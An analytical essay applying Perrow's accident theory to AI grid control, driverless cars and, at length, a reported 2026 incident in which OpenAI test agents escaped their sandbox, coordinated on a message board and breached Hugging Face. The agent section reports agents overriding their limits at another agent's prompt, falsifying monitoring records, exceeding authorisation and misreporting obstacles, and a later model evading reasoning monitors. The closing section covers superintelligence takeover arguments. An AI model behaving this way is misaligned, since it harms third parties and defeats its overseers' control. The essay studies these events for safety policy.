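The verdict on whole-grid control depends most on the cost of alternatives, which could change. If engineers found that conventional programs and regional controllers could no longer keep a mostly solar and wind-powered grid stable, giving up AI control would mean more blackouts or burning more fossil fuel. Operators could prepare for that by running a learned controller alongside the existing system for several years without letting it act, and comparing its commands with their own. This would reveal many of its mistakes at no risk, but not how the grid would have responded to its commands.

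The case for replacing a plant's safety shutdown system with AI is weaker, because a conventional system is cheap compared with the plant and engineers can test it. An AI can still add protection by triggering a shutdown earlier, as long as it cannot prevent one.

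## Driverless cars

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed one person, Elaine Herzberg, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash. But the software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, and each change erased its record of which way she was moving. Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking, and the employee who should have been watching the road was looking at her phone. This combination of failures made the crash close to a system accident.

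Perrow put highway safety among the systems to tolerate and improve, probably because a road accident rarely kills more than a few people. Still, about 40,900 people died on American roads in 2023.

Going by Perrow's chart alone, we would also tolerate a driverless car that killed twice as many people as human drivers do, as long as they died a few at a time. Regulators therefore still have to take unsafe cars off the road. California did so in October 2023, when it suspended the permits of the driverless taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the street.

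The system around a single driverless car includes its software and maps, the company's remote staff and everyone else on the street. The interactions are complex because the software has to interpret people who behave unpredictably. The coupling is very tight in the last second before a collision, but the gaps between vehicles usually keep one crash from causing many others. A crash seldom has more than a handful of victims, who may be passengers or bystanders. How much we would lose by giving up the car depends on whether it crashes less often than the person who would otherwise be driving.

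### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published the most data. Its researchers, Kusano and colleagues, wrote two peer-reviewed papers comparing its cars with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises both. The first, in 2024, covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury. The second, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. According to Waymo, its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at junctions than human drivers would have had, 92 per cent fewer with pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists.

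Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage in the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The confidence intervals below are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and leave out any uncertainty in the human rate.

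| Type of crash, whoever was at fault | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury at a junction, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
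| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |

Waymo's employees chose the method and wrote the papers, which is a reason for caution. But federal regulators require the crash reports, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation. One debatable assumption is that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74 per cent instead of 82.

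Insurance claims support the same conclusion. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than among human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

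Waymo's results do not show that other companies' cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than the human benchmark, and Cruise's crashed much more often.

The results are also weak evidence about other places. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have had some of their worst trouble. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, while a robotaxi often replaces a sober professional. Chen and Shladover compared Waymo with ride-hailing drivers, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles at that time.

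An American campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objects that Waymo has driven only about 0.004 per cent of what Americans drive in a year, according to The Verge Today (2026). That share has since doubled, but the precision of the comparison depends mostly on how many crashes Waymo has had, and its 183 injury crashes are more than enough for a precise comparison.

The objection is sound for deaths. At the national average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of human driving would lead to three or four deaths. By the 3/*n* rule, even a record with no deaths would show only that Waymo's rate was below about 86 per cent of that average. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to test deaths separately.

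### What a year's delay would cost

Any figure for lives saved therefore rests on an assumption about how far driverless cars reduce deaths. Given one, the cost of a delay is simple to calculate:

lives lost = *D* × *s* × *r* × *t*

Here *D* is the number of road deaths a year, *s* the share of miles that driverless cars would have driven, *r* the proportional reduction in deaths per mile, and *t* the delay in years. If driverless cars would have driven 10 per cent of American miles and halved the death rate on them, a year's delay would result in 40,900 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1, or about 2,050, additional deaths.

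| Share of American miles | Lives lost if the cars halve deaths | Lives lost if they cut deaths by 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0065% (4 million miles a week) | about 1 | about 2 |
| 1% | about 200 | about 330 |
| 10% | about 2,050 | about 3,270 |
| 50% | about 10,200 | about 16,400 |

In early 2026, Waymo was driving roughly four million miles a week. Waymo estimated that at this scale it prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. Pausing that service alone for a year would lead to very few additional deaths. But if the pause also set back the industry's growth by a year, driverless cars would reach every later stage of growth a year late. Over several decades, the additional deaths would total about as many as driverless cars would prevent in one year at the largest share of driving they eventually reached.

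The table probably overstates the savings at small shares, because robotaxis work in cities and Americans die at a higher rate per mile on country roads. Robotaxis may also add to total driving, because they travel empty between fares and people may take more trips. But with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, a Waymo could drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injuries increased, or two miles if the reduction were only 50 per cent. This margin is wider than Waymo says. It puts the rise in total driving needed for its cars to cause a net increase in crashes at more than 80 per cent.

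Governments could save some of the same lives with lower speed limits, better enforcement and automatic emergency braking. Driverless cars would then save fewer additional lives, but a country can adopt both. As with nuclear power, the harm from refusing driverless cars depends on what people would use instead, which for now is mostly cars with human drivers.

A delay can be worthwhile if it is narrow and the company uses it to fix a known fault. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest, so the ban probably caused few deaths.

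### The San Francisco power cut

A fleet is a different system from a single car because thousands of cars share the same software, mobile networks and remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark.

A Waymo treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But from about 5 p.m. they sent far more requests than usual, and the remote workers fell behind. Cars sat at junctions and added to the traffic jams.

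Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these were ordinary traffic delays. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

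The cars were working as Waymo had designed them to, but the queue for human help was the weak point. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with 20 requests a minute, but if the cars send 25, the queue grows by five every minute and reaches 300 cars after an hour. Waymo's real numbers are unknown because its representatives would not disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stoppage an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

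The stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews, who were already busier than usual because of the power cut. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three cases. Firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo to make room for other units, an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a Waymo blocked a fire crew heading to another fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The city did not report any deaths from the delays.

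Stopping was nevertheless a much milder failure than crashing. A stationary car on a city street is unlikely to hurt anyone, its passengers can get out, and a firefighter can move it. Stopping also loosens the coupling because it gives the company time to recover the fleet, whereas a collision does harm that can't be undone.

The danger of a driverless car stopping depends on where it stops. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze in the Chinese city of Wuhan. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, and that China later suspended new permits for autonomous driving. *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries. If this happened on a fast motorway, drivers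 behind could hit the stopped cars at full speed.

Many robotaxis stopping at once could also kill people during a disaster. When a wildfire reached Pacific Palisades in Los Angeles in January 2025, people abandoned their cars on a main road, and a bulldozer had to push the cars aside to let fire engines through. Thousands of stopped robotaxis could block an evacuation in the same way. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) wants regulators to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows.

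### A fault in every car

In April 2026 an empty Waymo slowed down for a flooded road but did not stop. The recall that followed covered 3,791 cars, all with the same fault, but every car had an interim update by the end of the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Thousands of human drivers could not be trained out of a dangerous habit that quickly.

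The fixes do not always work. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after its cars drove into closed highway work zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled its whole fleet, by then 4,488 cars, for entering closed freeway lanes. Federal investigators are also examining why its cars kept passing stopped school buses. The Straits Times reports that most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

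An update can also introduce a fault. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it in less than 90 minutes. Waymo responded to the San Francisco stoppage with an update that lets its cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. An error in that update could have caused collisions, whereas the older software caused only delays.

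As a rough worst case, suppose a faulty update makes every car's brakes fail at once. Half the cars are moving, all of those crash, and one crash in 100 kills someone, a somewhat higher share than among police-reported crashes in the United States. In a fleet of 4,488 cars, the fault would kill about 22 people. In a fleet of 20,000, it would kill 100, the number of passenger deaths that Perrow counted as a catastrophe. Driving 10 per cent of American miles would take about six million cars, each covering some 55,000 miles a year, and the same fault would then kill 30,000 people.

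These deaths would be scattered across many cities, so no city would suffer the kind of destruction that concerned Perrow most. But one fault would cause them all, and many of the victims would be bystanders. If the six million cars normally saved 2,050 lives a year, one such failure every 15 years would cancel the benefit.

Companies can reduce this risk cheaply by sending each update to a small part of the fleet first. If a faulty update reached only 1 per cent of the six million cars before anyone stopped it, about 300 people would die, and such a failure would have to happen almost seven times a year to cancel the benefit. Staged updates do not help with a flaw that is already in every car and appears on a particular date or when a shared satellite signal fails. To protect against such a flaw, each car needs an emergency brake that works independently of the main software. Cities are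 also safer if several companies with different software share the market.

| Question | One driverless car | A fleet running the same software |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system? | Car, software, remote staff and nearby road users | All the cars, with their updates, networks and remote staff |
| How complex is it? | High | Higher: cars far apart can fail for the same hidden reason |
| How tightly coupled? | Tight for a second or two | Loose if the cars can stop safely, very tight if a fault makes them crash |
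| Who could die? | A few passengers or bystanders | Tens of people today, thousands if fleets reach millions of cars |
| Cost of doing without | The deaths that human drivers would cause instead | The same, and it grows with the fleet |
| Verdict | Tolerate and improve, if its record is better than that of the drivers it replaces | Tolerate and improve now, restrict as it grows |

Perrow's rule can therefore allow an AI system that kills people, because human drivers kill more. The fleet should be restricted before it reaches about 20,000 cars, the size at which, on the assumptions above, a single fault could make about 10,000 of them crash at once. Regulators could then require staged updates, independent brakes and enough remote staff for a citywide emergency. A mass stop on city streets would justify such restrictions only if the fleet was large enough to block evacuation routes or delay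 most of a city's ambulances.

Abandoning driverless cars would be reasonable only if a fault could kill tens of thousands of people before anyone could intervene and neither staged updates nor independent brakes could prevent it. Even then, a government could first limit how many cars may run the same software. Perrow's measure leaves out sabotage, but an attacker who took over the update system could cause the same crashes on purpose. Limiting the number of cars that any one update can reach would protect against this too.

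## AI agents with access to live computer networks

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The break-in hurt no one, but unlike a reactor or a car, which doesn't look for ways to fail, these agents looked for ways around the barriers OpenAI had set up to contain them.

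### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into software supplied for the test and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its released models from hacking because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all use one internal server that supplied it and could reach the internet.

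OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to two months earlier, in May, when an agent in training could not find a file it needed and left a note on the shared server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some were using the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed part of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down, and engineers found that agents had taken control of it. The engineers took the server offline, closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Rebuilding the server erased the agents' messages, and the leaders of the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating.

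The next day an agent set up a new message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test joined it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They exploited previously unknown software flaws and used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public.

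In its technical report, OpenAI states that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI detected that intrusion on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack, and connected the two events the next day. California's attorney general, who later sued OpenAI, alleges that the repairs took Hugging Face's security team two weeks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

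Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that OpenAI withheld nothing else important to their conclusions. They relied on AI to read most of the records and said it was often unreliable. Their exact counts are therefore less certain than the main facts, which OpenAI's own investigation supports.

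### What the agents were trying to do

Most of the agents on the board had a task they could not complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. At least some of them were impossible because the flaw that the agent was supposed to use could not be exploited. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and its training had rewarded persistence and working with other agents.

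Investigators disagreed somewhat about the motive. According to early accounts, the agents were looking for the test answers, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. Their written reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained a flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

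The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One stopped because it had no authorisation to run code on Hugging Face's system, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop others from transferring private data. So the models had learned some relevant limits, but a message from another agent could override them.

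### A system accident or something else

The incident has several features of a system accident. All the agents depended on one shared server, which is one of Perrow's signs of complexity. The June alarm resembles the misleading light at Three Mile Island. Staff had asked the agents to hack, so signs of hacking looked like normal operation. When engineers repaired the server, they also erased evidence of a problem they had not yet understood.

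But a system accident is an interaction that nobody foresaw, and people at OpenAI had seen many parts of this one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises warnings that the company missed or did not act on. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He is arguing one side of a lawsuit, but OpenAI also accepts that some early signs should have led to a faster response. In this respect the incident resembles the Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado.

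The attack was not a component failure accident either, because no single failed part accounts for it and no designer had planned for the sequence of events. It depended on flaws at two companies, exposed login details, tasks with no solution, and monitors that OpenAI was not running on this test.

Neither category covers what the agents themselves contributed. In Perrow's accidents, failures such as a stuck valve and a blocked pipe coincide by chance. The agents instead searched for failures they could use, and chose each step because it helped them towards a goal. "Purposeful" here means only that they chose steps in this way, and does not imply that they experience anything.

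The difference can be put in numbers. Suppose an escape requires *k* separate flaws, and each of *N* agents has a chance *q* of finding any one of them. If the agents work alone, one of them has to find every flaw itself, and the chance of an escape is

1 − (1 − *q*ᵏ)ᴺ

If they share what they find, different agents can find different flaws, and the chance is

(1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ)ᵏ

If each of 1,200 agents has a 1 per cent chance of finding each of three flaws, the first formula gives 0.12 per cent and the second more than 99.99 per cent. Real flaws are harder to combine than this, since an agent may need to use one before it can look for the next. But METR also found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, so the message board was more dangerous than any one flaw in the software.

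This weakens the usual case for adding barriers. An engineer who puts three independent barriers in a plant can multiply their small probabilities of failure to get the chance that all three fail. Each extra barrier adds much less protection against agents that keep looking for a way through and share what they learn. Barriers still help if they are different enough from one another, and OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each purpose because agents may find and use any single mistake.

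Agents can also interfere with the records used to monitor them. METR found that about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated were false in places because agents had made one command look like another. The falsifications were small, but operators at Three Mile Island did not have to deal with a reactor that altered its own readings.

The attack belongs on the second chart, even though the theory behind the first explains only part of it. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, so it was an accident from the point of view of the people responsible and of the victims. One could still argue for leaving out purposeful agents, since Perrow left sabotage out of his measure of catastrophic potential. For the first chart, an assessor has to consider the connections that agents could make as well as those that engineers gave them.

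### Other escapes

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, searched its own records and found similar cases. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic had set up those tests incorrectly. One of the models published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. These cases look more like component failures than OpenAI's does, since the incorrect set-up caused much of the problem, but the models still attacked real targets.

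OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Infobae, Bonta alleges that only 27 of these cases were public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has yet ruled on the claims. One alleged case involved non-public data from Australian government websites. An OpenAI spokesman responded in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. This may be a fair complaint about being singled out, but it also suggests that one company's carelessness does not fully explain the escapes.

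### How far this was from a catastrophe

The agents mostly copied information and left Hugging Face's systems working. To kill many people, agents would have to reach computers that control something physical, such as hospital equipment or power stations, and damage them in many places before anyone could respond.

Deliberate attacks give some idea of the scale of possible harm. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in American hospitals from 2016 to 2021. In 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya program against Ukraine. It spread by itself to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, but few if any known deaths. A simultaneous attack on many hospitals could be much worse than the ransomware cases, because ambulances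 could not take patients to a nearby hospital instead. Agents that destroyed large power-grid transformers could cause a blackout lasting weeks, which might kill thousands of people.

No agent has come close to doing this by accident, and damaging a power station is unlikely to help an agent pass a test. But the harm in July was limited partly by luck. The agents happened to be looking for information about a scorer. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it did not stop it. METR found that activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but could not discover why they ended then. The possible death toll of a future accident is therefore very uncertain, and depends on how capable agents become and what they can reach.

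### The proposal to stop at partial autonomy

Seventeen months before the attack, four researchers at Hugging Face itself had argued for giving up agents of this kind. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, ranked AI systems by how much control the developer or user hands over:

1. The model produces an output, and the program does the same thing whatever the output is.
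2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and what to enter into it.
4. The model decides whether to take another step and what it should be.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

They argued that risks to people increase at each level, because an error can do more damage before a person sees it and a wrong output can become a wrong action. A system that makes up a fact misleads its reader, but one that can also act may send the falsehood to other people or delete a file because of it. They accepted that agents are useful, and thought that systems which leave a person some control have a better balance of benefit and risk. They thought the risks outweighed the benefits at the highest level, where an agent can write and run code beyond limits set in advance.

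The best reply comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), though it was not written as one. In it, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability and its environment. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, which goes from operating the agent to collaborating with it, advising it, approving its actions and finally only observing it. On this view, a developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval, so nobody has to give up the capability.

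The reply identifies a real weakness in Mitchell and colleagues' scale. Perrow's rule depends on who could die, which the scale does not measure. An agent that writes and runs code on a computer with no network connection is at the top level but can harm hardly anyone, while a model at the second level could choose between "launch" and "wait". The top level also includes ordinary programming assistants, which many people now use, so abandoning everything at that level would mean losing a great deal.

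Yet the Hugging Face incident also counts against the reply. OpenAI had chosen a closed environment, and the agents changed it. Once agents can give themselves internet access, or find other agents to take instructions from, a developer can no longer choose the environment independently of the agents' capability. Mitchell and colleagues were right that the ability to write and run code is important, because the agents used it to get out. Their proposal is most persuasive for agents that can do this and are close to a live network.

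### Three uses of agents

| Question | Agent in a sealed test | Agent with ordinary internet access | Large groups of agents in training, with a route to the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the system? | Agent, sandbox, shared servers and monitors | Agent, user, accounts and every site it can reach | All the agents, their shared servers, and outside networks |
| How complex is it? | High, but staff can simplify the sandbox | High: websites change and can mislead the agent | Very high: agents create connections and influence each other |
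| How tightly coupled? | Loose if the seal holds and staff can stop the test | Varies: loose if a person approves serious actions | Tight: one discovery reaches hundreds of agents |
| Who could die? | Hardly anyone unless it escapes | Probably few, more if it can reach hospitals or industrial controls | Unknown, possibly thousands as capabilities grow |
| Cost of doing without | High: companies would learn what a model can do only after release | High: people would lose much of the agent's usefulness | Low: training can continue offline |
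| Verdict | Tolerate and improve | Restrict | Abandon the route to the internet, keep the training |

Giving up sealed tests would be a mistake, because companies would then release models without knowing how well they can hack. A better test would have no shared server that could reach the internet, and it would not penalize an agent for reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for stopping safely when they can't complete a task.

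An ordinary user's agent could be allowed to search and read websites freely but need a person's approval for actions such as spending money, publishing software or using a password it has found. This restriction limits the damage one agent can do. It works less well for a company with thousands of agents, because people who have to approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

The third verdict relies mostly on the cost of alternatives. Nobody can show that groups of agents in training would kill thousands of people, so the case for abandonment based on catastrophic potential alone is weaker than it was for AI launch authority. But connecting the agents to the internet is worth little compared with even a small chance of a large disaster. If they needed websites to learn some essential skill, a developer could train them on stored copies instead of live sites.

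### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's own decisions provide evidence about that cost. After the incident, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, on models it planned to release. That pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Five days later, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

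The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access but did not say so publicly until 23 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, while Bonta says five, apparently because he counts from the announcement instead of the escape.

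| OpenAI's action in 2026 | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| July: withdrew ExploitGym and stopped using the research model, but kept a locked copy | Abandoning one model, reversibly |
| August: two-week training pause, largest run on hold | Temporary restriction |
| From August: more isolated sandboxes and compulsory monitoring | Improvement |
| September: 11-day pause for the most capable models | Temporary restriction |
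| September: shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Abandoning one version of a product |
| From October: training without internet access | Lasting restriction, if OpenAI keeps to it |
| November: released GPT-6.2 Astra | Improvement, by OpenAI's account |

None of these actions permanently ended a use of AI. The October restriction comes closest, since OpenAI kept training its agents but without a live internet connection. It had resumed training its best models within two weeks and released a new one in November, so working offline does not seem to have hindered it much. It is less certain that the agents are in fact offline. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape, and some reached the live internet through flaws that it then fixed. Afterwards the company said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes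 that are harder to exploit. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several more weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Monitoring is probably the most useful of the improvements. OpenAI now uses software to read the reasoning its agents write as they work and alert staff to dangerous plans. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the staff on call had let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring methods, so the monitors may do worse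 on an attack that looks different.

Abandoning one version of a model can have only a limited effect, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows. OpenAI held it back because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. The two performed about equally well on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, a fault similar to one that had stopped GPT-6.1. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

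## The proposal to abandon superintelligent AI

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work, including designing better AI. No company has demonstrated such a system, though several are trying to build one. Some scientists and campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence altogether before anyone builds it. This would be a broader step than OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which was one version of a product. OpenAI released another version less than two months later.

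### Who wants to stop what

The shortest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for going ahead. By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures. Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In the organisers' own polling, 64 per cent of people agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo, as the blogger Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.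 People who agree with a one-sentence statement may not have considered what they would lose under a ban.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) explains in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They suggest requiring international monitoring of anyone who owns more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Their proposed treaty would have no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

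In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,171 AI company employees asked for much less. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They requested only the means to slow down, although *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) presented the letter as a call to do so. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

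Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, but that this "does not mean halting". It proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but Amodei wanted the law to limit how fast AI may improve itself. He has a commercial interest in continuing, since Anthropic was, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, preparing to sell shares to the public.

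| Proposal | What would stop | When it would end | Nearest of Perrow's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Abandon, until both conditions hold |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Advanced AI, large unmonitored stocks of chips, research on algorithms | No date | Abandon, along with much of the technology around it |
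| Amodei | AI that improves itself without limits | No date, but development continues | Restrict |
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | Does not apply | None: it asks for the means to restrict |

Perrow never said what would persuade him to accept an abandoned technology again. The Statement makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting its prohibition, which brings it closer to the American rules on recombinant DNA. Those rules prohibited six classes of experiment until tests gave reassuring results. But the biologists knew which bacteria to test, and the Statement doesn't name a test that would produce a consensus.

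### From interacting failures to unwanted goals

Supporters of a ban agree with Perrow that some systems are too hard to understand for careful management to make them safe, and they share his concern for bystanders who never accepted the risk. But the accidents Perrow describes begin when something fails, such as a valve. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a catastrophe even if every part works, because the AI would pursue a goal nobody wanted it to have.

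Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers make a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well in training, not by writing its goals, and that many different goals could lead to the same good performance. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but supply almost no energy. An AI could likewise behave as intended in training and do something else once it had new options. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more computers and energy, and without people who might switch the AI off. They conclude that a superintelligence would have a reason to take the resources that people live on, and would be better than people at planning how to do so.

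Each step is plausible, but Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain, which requires every step to be very likely. The Hugging Face incident supports the part of their argument about obstacles, since OpenAI's agents broke through barriers to pursue a goal. But the goal came from the test they had been given, and some agents refused to join the attack. Nobody can yet observe what goals a superintelligence would have.

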